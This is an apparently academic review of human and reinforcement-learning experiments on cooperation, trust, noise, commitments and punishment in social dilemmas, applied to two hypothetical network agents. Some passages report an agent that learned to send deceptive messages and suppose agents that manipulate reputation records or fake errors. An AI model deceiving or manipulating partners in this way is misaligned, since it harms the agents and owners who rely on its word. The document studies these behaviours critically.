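People also cooperate for a while when they know which round is the last. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players learn to cooperate conditionally early in such games and defect towards the end. With experience they start defecting earlier, but the unravelling that theory predicts can take a long time.

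### What people expect of their partners

A low threshold could go with high cooperation for reasons unrelated to trust, so it helps to ask players directly what they expect. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) did this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with and without a known last round. Players' expectations about their partner's moves were generally accurate, though they differed considerably between players. These expectations mostly explained the strategy each player used, so many defectors were acting sensibly given what they believed.

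Aoyagi and colleagues found that players were too pessimistic early in a game when the last round was unknown, and too optimistic late in the game when it was known. In a 2021 version of the paper, they also report that players tended to overestimate how many others shared their strategy and underestimate how many used less cooperative ones.

That last finding makes cause and effect harder to separate. Someone who has decided to defect may conclude that others will defect too, in which case the belief follows from the choice. The experiments show that beliefs and strategies are correlated, but not that raising a player's trust would make that player cooperate.

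### When moves go wrong

In all these games, players' moves took effect as intended, and their partners saw them accurately. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) added execution noise in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. A computer sometimes reversed a player's intended move (one time in eight in some treatments), and the partner saw only the resulting move. The chance of another round was 7/8.

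Grim works badly at that error rate. In any round, there is a 23% chance that at least one of two cooperating players defects by accident, so two Grim players can expect cooperation to break down around the fourth round of a game that lasts eight rounds on average. Waiting for two defections in a row before retaliating is much safer, because a partner who means to cooperate has only a 1.6% chance of accidentally defecting in both of two given consecutive rounds.

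In experiments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, people who used cooperative strategies earned more than those who used uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, and Grim is neither. Leniency protects cooperation in much the same way as generous tit-for-tat does.

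Noise also reveals more about players' strategies, because two players who cooperate throughout never show how they would respond to a defection. In the estimates that Dal Bó and Fréchette reproduce, 24% of players in the error-free version of the same experiment are classified as unconditional cooperators, compared with at most 8% in any other treatment they list. Some of these players may have been willing to retaliate, but only after more defections than they encountered.

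### Laboratory arms races

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model on 160 people, each of whom played once. Arming against an unarmed opponent gained a player 5 points, and staying unarmed against an armed opponent lost 11. Arming cost 3 points for 10% of players, 5.1 for 40%, and either 9 or 8 for the remaining half, depending on the version. Players knew these proportions and their own cost, but not their opponent's.

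The first group does best by arming whatever happens. A 10% risk of meeting one of them makes arming worthwhile at any cost up to 5.6, so the second group arms too. Half the players are now armed, which makes arming worthwhile at costs up to 8. Arming out of fear should therefore be able to stop at half the players when the peaceful players' cost is 9, and Khan intended it to spread to everyone when the cost is 8.

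| Peaceful players' cost of arming | Players who armed without messages | Players who armed after exchanging messages |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The difference between 22 and 26 is not statistically significant. Khan suggests that people do not reason through enough steps for fear to spread as the model predicts. That may be right, but the test was weak. At a cost of exactly 8, a peaceful player who expects half the others to arm is indifferent, so staying unarmed is still consistent with equilibrium. At a cost of 9, universal arming is also an equilibrium. The two versions therefore allow much the same behaviour, so the result provides little evidence for or against contagion.

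Talk had a much clearer effect. Before choosing, players could exchange non-binding messages in free text for a limited time. Only 3 in 40 then armed, slightly fewer than the roughly 4 in 40 whose payoffs favoured arming whatever the other player did. So talk worked better here than in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, where the most aggressive players always arm. Free text lets players say more than "Hawk" or "Dove", and some people may have kept their word because they dislike lying, which the payoffs leave out. A program that only maximises its score would not have that reason to keep its word.

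In further experiments, Khan added a third party who could recommend an aggressive move, much like the extremist in the theory. More players were aggressive in some of these treatments, but never significantly more.

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let players accumulate weapons over 13 rounds. Players earned money from lotteries and could buy one "rocket" per round for AU$1. For AU$1.50, the player with more rockets could strike, which wiped out the other's lottery earnings so far and 90% of those to come. If both had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. Strikes brought no profit, so players who cared only about money, and expected the same of their opponent, would never have bought a rocket. Yet in a similar earlier game by Abbink and de Haan, without the rockets, fear led up to 80% of participants to strike.

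Hiding the rocket counts made strikes much rarer, although players bought about as many rockets as when the counts were visible. A player who can't see the other's arsenal risks self-destruction by attacking. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket, which ruled out a balance of power, sharply increased strikes. When players earned their money by bargaining with each other, so that a strike would end a profitable relationship, they struck less often but did not necessarily arm less. These results support the theoretical point that openness can be dangerous when it reveals who is weak. However, they concern openness about strength, and knowing an opponent's intentions could have a quite different effect.

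### When everyone can see who contributes

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) studied a dilemma in which the temptation to defect came from greed. They put 120 people into groups of five to play Clean Up, a video game that works like a public goods game. Players earn points by picking apples, but apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in which every player had a distinct colour and a bar showing how much they had cleaned. In seven other episodes, each player saw the other four as identical and could see only their own bar.

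Groups earned an average of 1,227 points per episode when contributions were visible and 982 when they were anonymous. They spent 396 steps cleaning in the visible episodes and 337 in the anonymous ones. Participants later rated how much they had worried about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale for the visible episodes and 1.8 for the anonymous ones.

Reputation does not explain the whole difference, because visibility had at least two other effects. It helped players coordinate, and McKee and colleagues attribute 71 of the 245 extra points to better turn-taking at the river. It also helped players identify shirkers to punish, since any player could give up 4 points to take 40 from another. The same five people played together throughout and watched each other directly, so reputation here does not mean information that reaches outsiders.

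The payoffs gave players a reason to shirk when others cleaned, but no reason to shirk out of fear that others would. A player who shirked while the other four cleaned picked 466 apples on average, compared with 372 when all five cleaned. But a lone cleaner picked 150, more than the 110 each player picked when nobody cleaned. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether visible records reassure people who would defect only because they distrust their partners.

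*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that reanalyses data from the same 120 people, so it is not a replication. It interprets their behaviour as competitive altruism, in which people try to look at least as generous as others because this makes them attractive partners. Learning agents with a built-in penalty for cleaning less than the group average also earned more when contributions were visible (604 points compared with 339). Hughes and colleagues accept that other motives might explain the human results equally well. Their claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation in people is too strong, because anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as many points as groups whose contributions were visible.

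### What changes with software agents

The sums in these experiments were small. Khan's participants earned about £7 on top of a show-up fee, and McKee and colleagues' participants earned about £31. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that multiplying all the payoffs did not significantly change cooperation, as the theory predicts, but they could test this only with amounts that laboratories can afford. If Northnet's agent exposes its customer list, the loss could be far larger, and the owner would bear it, not the agent making the choice.

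People and AI agents are harder to match on practice. The survey's estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases first-round cooperation by 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 in their fifteenth. A reinforcement-learning agent may play far more than fifteen games before researchers measure its cooperation. McKee and colleagues trained each of theirs on 100 million steps. But a language-model agent that keeps no notes between jobs plays every game as if it were its first. To compare either kind of agent with people, researchers have to choose how experienced the people should be, and that choice can change the answer.

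Results from experiments with people also apply less well to AI agents because agents can be copied. People are often wrong to assume that others play as they do, but an agent facing a copy of itself with the same instructions may be right. It could then have good reason to trust the copy even if the two have never interacted. But copies can also share a bad habit, such as retaliating after every misread message, whereas a laboratory group usually includes some lenient players.

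People who take part in experiments already care what others think of them, and perhaps about keeping promises. AI agents have such preferences only if their developers instil them, deliberately or not. Hughes and colleagues note that most learning algorithms don't cooperate at all in the game Clean Up without some addition of this kind. Language models may have picked up some human habits from their training text, but experiments on people can't show whether they have. An agent trained only to maximise its owner's profit might treat a visible record of past behaviour as something to manipulate.

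## Reinforcement-learning experiments on uncertainty

In experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, researchers can introduce one kind of uncertainty at a time. Human participants may be unsure about their partner, the rules and their own goals all at once.

### When agents misread the payoffs

In 2024, Orzan and colleagues trained ten agents to play the public goods game. In each of 10,000 training periods, a pair of agents played 200 rounds with a multiplication factor between 0.5 and 3.5, picked for that period. The agents used Q-learning with a very small neural network, whose only input was the factor. In the noisy version, every reading of the factor contained a random error with a standard deviation of 2.

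Without noise, the agents cooperated in 78% of moves when the factor was 1.5, a value that makes the game a social dilemma, and in 98% when it was 3.5, a value at which contributing is best for everyone. With noise, these rates fell to 16% and 40%. At a factor of 3.5, the drop in cooperation reduced an agent's average earnings from 13.8 coins per round to 8.

Trust plays no part in this choice, because an agent that contributes its four coins gets back twice the factor whatever its partner does. A selfish agent should therefore contribute whenever it expects the factor to be above 2. The factors in training are spread evenly around 2 and the errors are symmetric, so an agent with a single reading does best by contributing when that reading exceeds 2. If the true factor is 1.5, the reading exceeds 2 40% of the time. The last column of the table gives this benchmark for each game.

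| True factor | No noise | Noise | Noise, with reputation | Noise, with intrinsic reward | Best selfish use of one noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 77% |

With noise alone, the agents cooperated about half as often as the benchmark in every game. They became too pessimistic, even by selfish standards. They also had no memory, so they could not average their readings over 200 rounds, which would have told them the factor almost exactly.

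Two remedies brought cooperation close to the benchmark. The first was reputation under stern judging, with each agent seeing its partner's rating. The software that assigned the ratings had access to the true factor and left ratings unchanged when the factor was below 1, so no agent's rating fell because it refused to contribute to a shrinking pot. The ratings were therefore based on better information than the agents had. Reputation might help less if the judges were as unsure of the payoffs as the agents were.

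The second remedy was an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. This made up 90% of the agent's reward and came from an imagined round against a copy of itself, scored as if the agent's noisy reading were correct. The other 10% came from the actual game. Cooperating with a copy earns more reward than defecting whenever the factor is above 1, because the copy cooperates too.

Both remedies also caused cooperation at a factor of 0.5, where every contribution makes the pair poorer. Some of this cooperation is unavoidable, since even the benchmark agent contributes 23% of the time. It also does little damage, as the intrinsic reward lowered average earnings in that game from 3.8 coins to 3.4 but raised them from 8 to 11.8 at a factor of 3.5. The intrinsic reward would do net harm only if games with a factor below 1 were far more common than they were in training.

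Orzan and colleagues also replaced some of the learners with agents that always follow the norm, cooperating with any partner in good standing if their own reading is at least 1. When half the agents did this, cooperation rose to 64% at a factor of 1.5, but also to 34% at 0.5. Adding the intrinsic reward to this mixture separated the games best, with 15% cooperation at 0.5 and 91% at 3.5.

The results for larger shares of norm-followers are hard to reconcile with the described noise. With 90% norm-followers, the reported cooperation rate at a factor of 1 is 98%. But a norm-follower with such noisy readings would see a factor of at least 1 only half the time, so the group could cooperate in at most about 55% of moves. Perhaps the norm-followers saw the factor more accurately than described, or the index left them out.

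### Does noise really reduce cooperation?

The fall in cooperation from 78% to 16% in the social dilemma may be less important than it looks, because 78% was far above the equilibrium of zero. When Orzan and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each factor, the agents defected at a factor of 1.5 even without noise, so there was no cooperation for noise to reduce.

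Orzan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the 78%. Q-learning with a neural network is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The training range also contained three times as many games with a factor above 2 as games with a factor below 1, and a single network may carry over what it learns in the games above 2 to the dilemmas between 1 and 2. This mistake is easy to miss because contributing at a factor of 1.5 loses an agent only one coin per round, compared with three at 0.5.

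An earlier experiment by the same group started from the equilibrium, and noise had the opposite effect. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, trained pairs of agents with a different method, which adjusts the probability of each action directly. They used four factors and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without noise, the agents cooperated 2% of the time at a factor of 1.5 and always at 2.5. With noise, they cooperated 20% of the time at 1.5 and 76% at 2.5. Noise of this size puts an agent's reading of the factor on the wrong side of 2 about 16% of the time in both games, so confusion between neighbouring games explains most of the change.

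*Learning to Cooperate under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, a set of undated slides by Grossi, Orzan and colleagues, concludes that uncertainty seems to increase cooperation, but that nobody yet understands exactly when. The two experiments are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because noise makes different games look alike and so makes behaviour in them more similar. Whether cooperation in the dilemma rises or falls then depends on how much the agents cooperated without noise. The harm from uncertainty where interests align is the more reliable finding, since it appears in both experiments.

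The group also tested attitudes to risk in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024). An agent's utility is its return from the pot, raised to a power *β*, plus the coins it kept. Agents with a *β* below 1, which is meant to represent risk aversion, cooperated much less, with or without noise. Under noise, agents with a *β* above 1 cooperated more in games where defection is the better choice.

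However, the exponent changes how the agent values the common pot even when there is no risk. With a *β* of 0.5, a factor of 3.5 and a partner certain to contribute, contributing is worth √14, or 3.7, and keeping the coins is worth √7 + 4, or 6.6. The agent therefore defects although nothing is uncertain. The exponent also applies to the average return, so the agent values a steady pot and an erratic one equally if their averages are the same. The experiment is better evidence about agents that undervalue a common pot than about agents that fear risk.

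### When one agent knows more

Payoff uncertainty is often one-sided. For example, Northnet's agent may know exactly what pooled logs are worth while Southnet's agent has to guess. In the 2023 experiment, Orzan and colleagues let an informed agent send an uncertain one a message before each game. The messages had no fixed meaning, so the agents had to learn how to use them.

| True factor | Uncertain agent cooperates, no messages | Uncertain agent cooperates, with messages | Informed agent cooperates, with messages |
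|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 95% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 96% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 97% | 89% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 97% | 90% |

The informed agent learned to deceive. Its messages led the uncertain agent to cooperate in every game, including those where the informed agent usually defected. At a factor of 0.5, the uncertain agent's average earnings fell from about 3.5 coins to 1.2.

The reported cooperation rates imply that the uncertain agent earned less with messages than without them in all four games, yet it kept responding to them. The training method explains at least part of this. Orzan and colleagues gave agents a bonus for letting messages change their actions, because learners otherwise tend to ignore a new channel. Without this bonus, an agent might have learned to disregard a deceptive partner. The uncertain agent was also less easily deceived when given an explicit statistical model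 of the factors it had observed, and its cooperation rate at 0.5 fell to 47%.

When both agents were equally unsure, messages raised cooperation at a factor of 1.5 from 20% to 54%, and to 65% if the agents also had the statistical model. The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), reports the same contrast between equal and unequal uncertainty.

### A partner that is still learning

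Even an agent that knows the payoffs exactly may face a partner whose behaviour keeps changing because it too is learning. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an assurance game. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 5, defecting earns 2 whatever the partner does, and cooperating alone loses 5. An agent therefore expects to earn more by cooperating only if it is more than 70% confident that its partner will cooperate.

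A learner's exploratory defection can look the same to its partner as a deliberate one. Suppose that Southnet's agent cooperates 75% of the time and defects the rest of the time only to explore. Northnet's agent earns 2.5 on average by cooperating, half a point more than by defecting. But each round of cooperating earns it either 5 or −5, with a standard deviation of 4.3. It would need about 75 rounds for the typical error in its measured average to fall to half a point, the size of the advantage. A few unlucky rounds can make it cooperate less, which gives Southnet's agent, also learning, less reason to cooperate.

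Ganguly and colleagues argue that cooperation near the threshold collapses exponentially, but their formula doesn't establish this. In the formula, the probability of cooperating falls towards the threshold and never crosses it.

Their argument about caution is sounder. One common way to make an agent robust is to have it value each action at its average payoff minus some multiple *k* of the standard deviation. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is then the better choice only if

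10*q* − 5 − 10*k*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) ≥ 2

Defecting always earns 2, so the penalty applies only to cooperation. The confidence threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.87 with *k* = 0.5 and to 0.94 with *k* = 1. An owner who makes an agent more cautious in this way also makes it more likely to defect out of fear.

Ganguly and colleagues propose making the agent's learning more cautious instead. Their agent adjusts its probability of cooperating after every move. If the move earned more than the recent average, the agent makes that move more likely, and if it earned less, less likely. The agent also keeps a running estimate *p* of how often its partner cooperates. After its own cooperative moves, it multiplies the adjustment by a trust factor:

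trust factor = 1 / (1 + *βp*(1 − *p*))

The factor is smallest at *p* = 0.5, where the partner is least predictable. With *β* = 1, this minimum is 0.8, so the agent never shrinks an adjustment by more than a fifth. Adjustments after defections stay at full size.

### Does the trust factor move the threshold?

Multiplying every adjustment by the same positive number would change how fast an agent learns but not the direction. The threshold would stay where it was, and a collapse would only take longer. The trust factor might do more because it applies only to cooperative moves. Whether it does depends on the recent average with which the agent compares its payoffs. Call this average *B*. The agent becomes more cooperative if

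*B* + trust factor × (average payoff from cooperating − *B*) > 2

If *B* accurately reflects the agent's current situation, the threshold does not move. At the threshold, cooperating and defecting both earn 2, so *B* is also 2 and the trust factor multiplies zero. On either side of the threshold, the direction of learning is the same as before.

The threshold does move if the average is out of date. Suppose the agent has been doing well, so that *B* is still 4 when its partner becomes less reliable. With *β* = 1, the agent keeps learning to cooperate if the partner cooperates at least 66% of the time, instead of 70%. If the agent has been doing badly and *B* is 0, the threshold rises to 74%. The trust factor therefore protects established cooperation for a while, but makes recovery after a bad period slightly harder.

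Ganguly and colleagues state as a theorem that the threshold always falls, by *β* times 0.021 in this game. That amount is correct only if *B* is one point above the safe payoff. Their list of predictions also gives a new threshold of 0.58 for this game, but the formula gives 0.68.

In the main experiment, a small change to the learning rule had a large effect on cooperation. Agents with *β* = 1 cooperated more than 92% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% for an ordinary learner. With *β* = −1, which enlarges the adjustments, agents cooperated about 10% of the time.

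The experiment doesn't test the problem it was meant to solve, because the opponent wasn't learning. The software drew the opponent's probability of cooperating at random at every step, so the opponent never reacted to the agent and no spiral of mutual learning could start. Such an opponent cooperates half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, cooperating earns an average of 0 and defecting earns 2, so an agent that cooperated 92% of the time would have learned the worse strategy.

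A second simulation gave the opposite result. When the partner's moves were 40% noise, agents with *β* = 1 or 2 ended at about 50% cooperation, while those with *β* = −1 and ordinary learners stayed above 90%. Ganguly and colleagues call *β* = 1 "risk-seeking" in the first experiment and "risk-averse" in the second. The second experiment may have penalised variable payoffs instead of damping the learning, which would fit their argument about caution. Either way, ordinary learners kept cooperating, although the paper's theory predicts that their cooperation would collapse.

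### Accident or intent

An agent that sees a defection could also estimate how likely the partner was to have intended it. Mahadew and Shock built agents that do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where execution noise reverses each intended move with probability *ε*.

Suppose that *ε* is 5%, and that Northnet's agent has learned that after a round of mutual cooperation, its partner means to cooperate again 95.4% of the time. In 1,000 such rounds, the partner means to cooperate in 954, and about 48 of those moves come out as defections. It means to defect in the other 46, and about 44 of those do. So of roughly 92 observed defections, 48 are accidents, and the chance that any one of them was an accident is 52%. In general, if *p* is the probability that the partner means to cooperate, Bayes' rule gives

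chance of an accident = *εp* / (*εp* + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *p*))

This exceeds one half exactly when *p* is greater than 1 − *ε*, so more noise makes a defection easier to excuse at a given level of trust. An agent that excuses defections that were probably accidents must start out more than 95% sure of its partner if 5% of moves go wrong, but only more than 85% sure if 15% do.

But noise also changes how much the agents trust each other. The table shows the results for two such agents that played 5,000 rounds together. The trust shown is what they had learned by round 500.

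| Moves that go wrong | Trust after mutual cooperation | Trust needed to excuse a defection | Chance that a defection was an accident | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 95% | 52% | 80% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90% | 52% | 60% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 85% | 36% | 25% |

The errors directly cause part of the decline, because two agents that always mean to cooperate would both do so in 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds at these error rates. But the drop between 10% and 15% is much larger than errors alone would cause. Agents no longer trusted each other enough to excuse a defection, so they began to retaliate, and every deliberate defection lowered the trust that both had learned. Each correctly concluded that the other was now hostile, so better inference would not have helped at this stage.

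The rule for a single defection is a simplification. The agents looked up to five rounds ahead, and by Mahadew and Shock's calculation they could have attributed two defections in five rounds to accident at all three noise levels. Mahadew and Shock attribute the failure to the falling chance that a partner keeps intending to cooperate for five rounds in a row, which was 79%, 61% and 26% at the three levels. These figures closely match the observed cooperation rates, but Mahadew and Shock concede that three points can't establish the relationship. Considering only whether a defection is more likely an accident than not also leaves out what is at stake. An agent with a lot to lose might reasonably stop cooperating even at a 60% chance of an accident.

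### How much the inference adds

Mahadew and Shock compared these inferring agents with similar "literal" agents, which took every move at face value. In shorter tuning runs with 5% noise, two inferring agents both cooperated in 82% of rounds, compared with 64% for two literal agents. With 15% noise, the figures were 37% for the inferring agents and 46% for the literal agents. The literal agents' cooperation fell gradually as noise increased.

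The comparison favours the inferring agents, because they knew the true error rate and the others didn't. Two agents following a fixed rule, generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three, would both cooperate in about 77%, 62% and 52% of rounds at 5%, 10% and 15% noise. That roughly matches the inferring agents at the two lower noise levels and is twice their rate at the highest.

The inferring agents had no sudden collapse against tit-for-tat, which can't lose trust in its partner. Mahadew and Shock report that the inferring agents had a consistent advantage over the literal-minded agents until the two converged at 25% noise. The advantage seems small, since both kinds cooperated with tit-for-tat at similar rates in the tuning runs. Their average scores in those runs differed by no more than 0.03 points per round at noise levels up to 20%.

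Curiosity contributed more to cooperation than inference did. The agents chose moves partly for their expected payoff and partly for what they would learn about the partner. With this curiosity, the inferring agents achieved mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner in 70% of rounds at 10% noise. Without it, neither kind of agent exceeded 20% at any substantial noise level. This supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's suggestion that agents could escape a conflict by occasionally cooperating to see whether the partner responds.

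The agents' starting beliefs mattered just as much near the point of collapse. In the main experiment, agents began with no opinion about how a partner would respond. When Mahadew and Shock had both agents begin by expecting reciprocity, they cooperated in 71% of rounds at 15% noise, almost the maximum of 72%, compared with 14% when both began by expecting defection. The collapse between 10% and 15% noise is therefore not a fixed limit for agents that infer intentions, and developers may be able to avoid it through the expectations they build in.

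These runs also provide the test that Ganguly and colleagues' experiment lacked, because both agents were learning. Among agents that looked five rounds ahead, at 5% noise, those that revised their model of the partner every 5 rounds achieved mutual cooperation in 16% of rounds, while those that revised it every 50 rounds reached 82%. Against tit-for-tat, frequent revision was slightly better. Learning quickly therefore does harm mainly when the partner is learning too, since each agent then reacts to what may be only a passing change in the other. These results make Ganguly and colleagues' idea of damping the learning look more promising than their own results do.

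Mahadew and Shock found almost no benefit from inference in an assurance game, and concluded that judging intentions matters only where agents are tempted to exploit each other. Their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because its payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a confidence threshold of only 50%. In a game with a threshold of 75%, an agent that wrongly blamed its partner for an accident could easily lose enough trust to fall below it, even though neither agent would gain from exploiting the other.

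### What small simulated games can show

These games are simple enough that we can calculate what a sensible agent would do and compare it with what the learners did. The comparison shows that the agents with noisy readings were too pessimistic, and that cooperating with a random opponent was probably a mistake. Nobody can calculate such a benchmark for two agents negotiating over network logs.

The same experiments can also show that a cause is sufficient for conflict. Two agents that want to cooperate, know the error rate and reason correctly about it can still end up in lasting conflict, so developers cannot rely on better reasoning alone to prevent retaliation.

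The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over, and sometimes even its direction doesn't. In Orzan and colleagues' 2023 experiment, messages between two agents who both knew the factor barely affected cooperation in the games where contributing was best for everyone. With three agents and a factor of 3.5, messages cut cooperation from 95% to 33%, although contributing was still the best choice for each agent.

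The noise in these studies is also unusually simple, since it is random, independent of what the agents do, and the same in every round. If Southnet's agent could claim that its defections were transfer errors, Northnet's agent could not treat the error rate as known, and a rule that excuses probable accidents would give Southnet's agent a reason to fake them.

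## Reinforcement-learning experiments on commitments, punishment and trust scores

The learners in the previous experiments mostly had to cope with uncertainty through their own choices. Other experiments give learning agents extra tools, such as binding commitments, fines and running scores of each other's conduct. Their results are easy to overinterpret, because the researchers often build in behaviour that a selfish agent might not choose.

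### How agents learn to make binding deals

The earlier approach to commitment was the formal contracts of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, in which learning agents voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. Their method, differentiable commitment learning, binds the agents' actions instead. Each round has three steps:

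1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the software carries out the proposals. If any agent refuses, all of them choose their actions freely.

Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit, and how to act when there is no deal. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and subtracted 3 from each payoff. On the original scale, a deal to cooperate gives each agent 2 instead of the 1 it gets when both defect, so both have a reason to commit. If Northnet's agent proposes to defect while Southnet's proposes to cooperate, the deal would give Southnet's agent 0, so that agent learns to refuse.

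The best proposal for Northnet's agent depends on how Southnet's agent responds. Suppose Southnet's agent proposes cooperation, and accepts a fair deal with probability *q* and an exploitative one with probability *r*. Northnet's agent then earns 1 + *q* on average by proposing cooperation and 1 + 2*r* by proposing defection. Proposing cooperation earns more only if Southnet's agent is more than twice as likely to accept a fair deal as an exploitative one. Early in training, when it might accept either kind of deal half the time, proposing defection earns more.

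The method is named after a calculation that ordinary independent learners don't make. Each agent works out how a small change in its proposals would change its partner's chance of committing, and how that would change its own reward. In one version, an agent can read its partner's commitment rule directly, and in another it estimates the rule from the partner's behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal. The penalty discourages exploitative proposals before partners have learned to refuse them. But it requires estimating what each deal is worth to the other agents, which is hard when payoffs are uncertain. It also makes the proposer's training less than entirely selfish, although each agent can still refuse any deal.

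### Commitments against contracts and mediators

In the prisoner's dilemma, the committing agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. The version that had to estimate its partner's rule learned to do the same, but its behavior fluctuated more during training.

| Method | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Mutual cooperation |
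| Mediator that maximises total reward | Second-best result |
| The same mediator, required to leave agents no reason to deviate | Settled on neither cooperation nor defection |
| Contracts with learned payments | Mutual defection |
| Independent learning | Mutual defection |

Contracts failed in this game even though a payment slightly above 1 point makes cooperation the best choice. Zhu and colleagues explain that without a hand-designed set of contracts, the agents never found one that both would accept. The result therefore shows that contracts are hard to find by trial and error, but not that they work less well once agents have one.

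The committing agents also did best in a game where no single-round deal could help both. If only one agent gave way, it lost 1 point and its partner gained 2. Any other pair of moves gave both nothing. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns giving way, which earns each an average of half a point per round. Agents using the other methods earned much less.

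In public goods games with a factor of 1.5 and two, three, five or ten agents, the agents unanimously accepted more than 99% of joint proposals. They had all trained with the extra penalty and learned by the same method. The shared method matters because a single refusal cancels the deal for everyone. If each of ten agents independently refused 5% of the time, only about 60% of deals would survive.

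The agents did not become more trusting. Without a deal, their probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma fell to zero, and they also learned to accept deals in which they defected and their partner cooperated. The software enforced every deal perfectly, so an agent did not need to predict whether its partner would keep its word. The experiment shows that selfish learners can find good deals when enforcement is free and certain. It does not address how to provide that enforcement between two real networks, or how to describe the actions in a deal. These agents chose from a fixed list of actions, whereas language-model agents can negotiate contracts in words.

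### Learning which actions to fine

Agents can fine each other without a prior agreement, but each agent has to decide what counts as defection. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns this from its own losses. Before the main training, the agent trains a neural network to predict which of a partner's possible actions would hurt the agent most in the current situation. The network gives each action a probability, and a higher probability means more harm. If the partner takes an action with an above-average probability, the agent treats it as a defection.

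The size of the fine depends on this probability divided by the highest probability for any action. The most harmful action therefore receives the full fine, and less harmful actions receive a fraction of it. In a public goods game with partial contributions, agents that gave nothing received the full fine, and two kinds of partial contributor received 79% and 70% of it. The punisher also loses reward when it fines another agent. In the main experiments, it lost as much as the agent it fined.

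The agent tracks how often each partner defects over successive periods so that it doesn't waste points fining partners that don't respond. It starts by fining every defection, then lowers the chance of a fine by the share of past periods in which punishment seemed to fail. If punishment seemed to fail in four out of ten periods, the agent fines 60% of defections.

Tang and colleagues calculate how large fines must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game. Five agents have one coin each, and contributions are tripled and split equally among them. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its coin, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the other four agents each fine a defector more than 0.1 coins, contributing becomes the better choice. In simulations, fines of 0.3 coins or more produced full cooperation, even when punishers paid 1.4 coins for each fine they imposed.

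Adaptive punishment was also tested in four small video games. In one, two agents collected coins, and taking a coin of the partner's colour earned an agent 1 point but lost the partner 2. The others were a stag hunt, a snow-clearing game in which agents were tempted to leave the work to others, and a foraging game in which a few agents could take forbidden berries that spoiled the harvest for everyone. Adaptive punishment earned the highest group reward in all four. D3C, a method in which agents learn to give weight to each other's rewards, came second in the coin and snow-clearing games but did worse than ordinary independent learners at foraging.

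Adaptive punishment has an advantage in the comparison because a fixed formula imposes the fines, and its agents learn only how to play the rest of the game. In most of the rival methods, agents had to learn when punishing was worthwhile. Punishment benefits the whole group, but only the punisher gives up reward to carry it out, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others. The experiment shows that learners respond well to well-aimed fines, but it doesn't show that selfish learners would give up reward to impose them. Tang and colleagues also set the fines for each game to offset the gain from defecting, which requires knowing the payoffs.

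### When fines hit the innocent

Tang and colleagues tested two weaker versions of their method. One fined every detected defection, even when the fines had little effect. The other replaced the trained detector with an untrained network, so it fined more or less arbitrary actions. The table gives the group's reward from the game before subtracting fines.

| Version | Coin game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
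|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Fines every detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |
| Untrained detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 61 |

Badly aimed fines removed between 73% and almost all of the group's reward. Adjusting the chance of a fine made hardly any difference among agents that all used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment did save points against a partner that always defected, but a stubborn defector can exploit this by ignoring the fines until its partners stop imposing them.

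Even a trained detector can punish harmless conduct, because it compares actions only with each other. Suppose that Southnet's agent can send complete logs in two formats, and one is slower to read, which leaves Northnet's agent a hundredth of a point worse off. If the detector has learned this correctly, it gives the slower format a probability that is only slightly above average but is still the highest, so Southnet's agent receives the full fine for using it. Setting a minimum level of harm for fines would prevent this.

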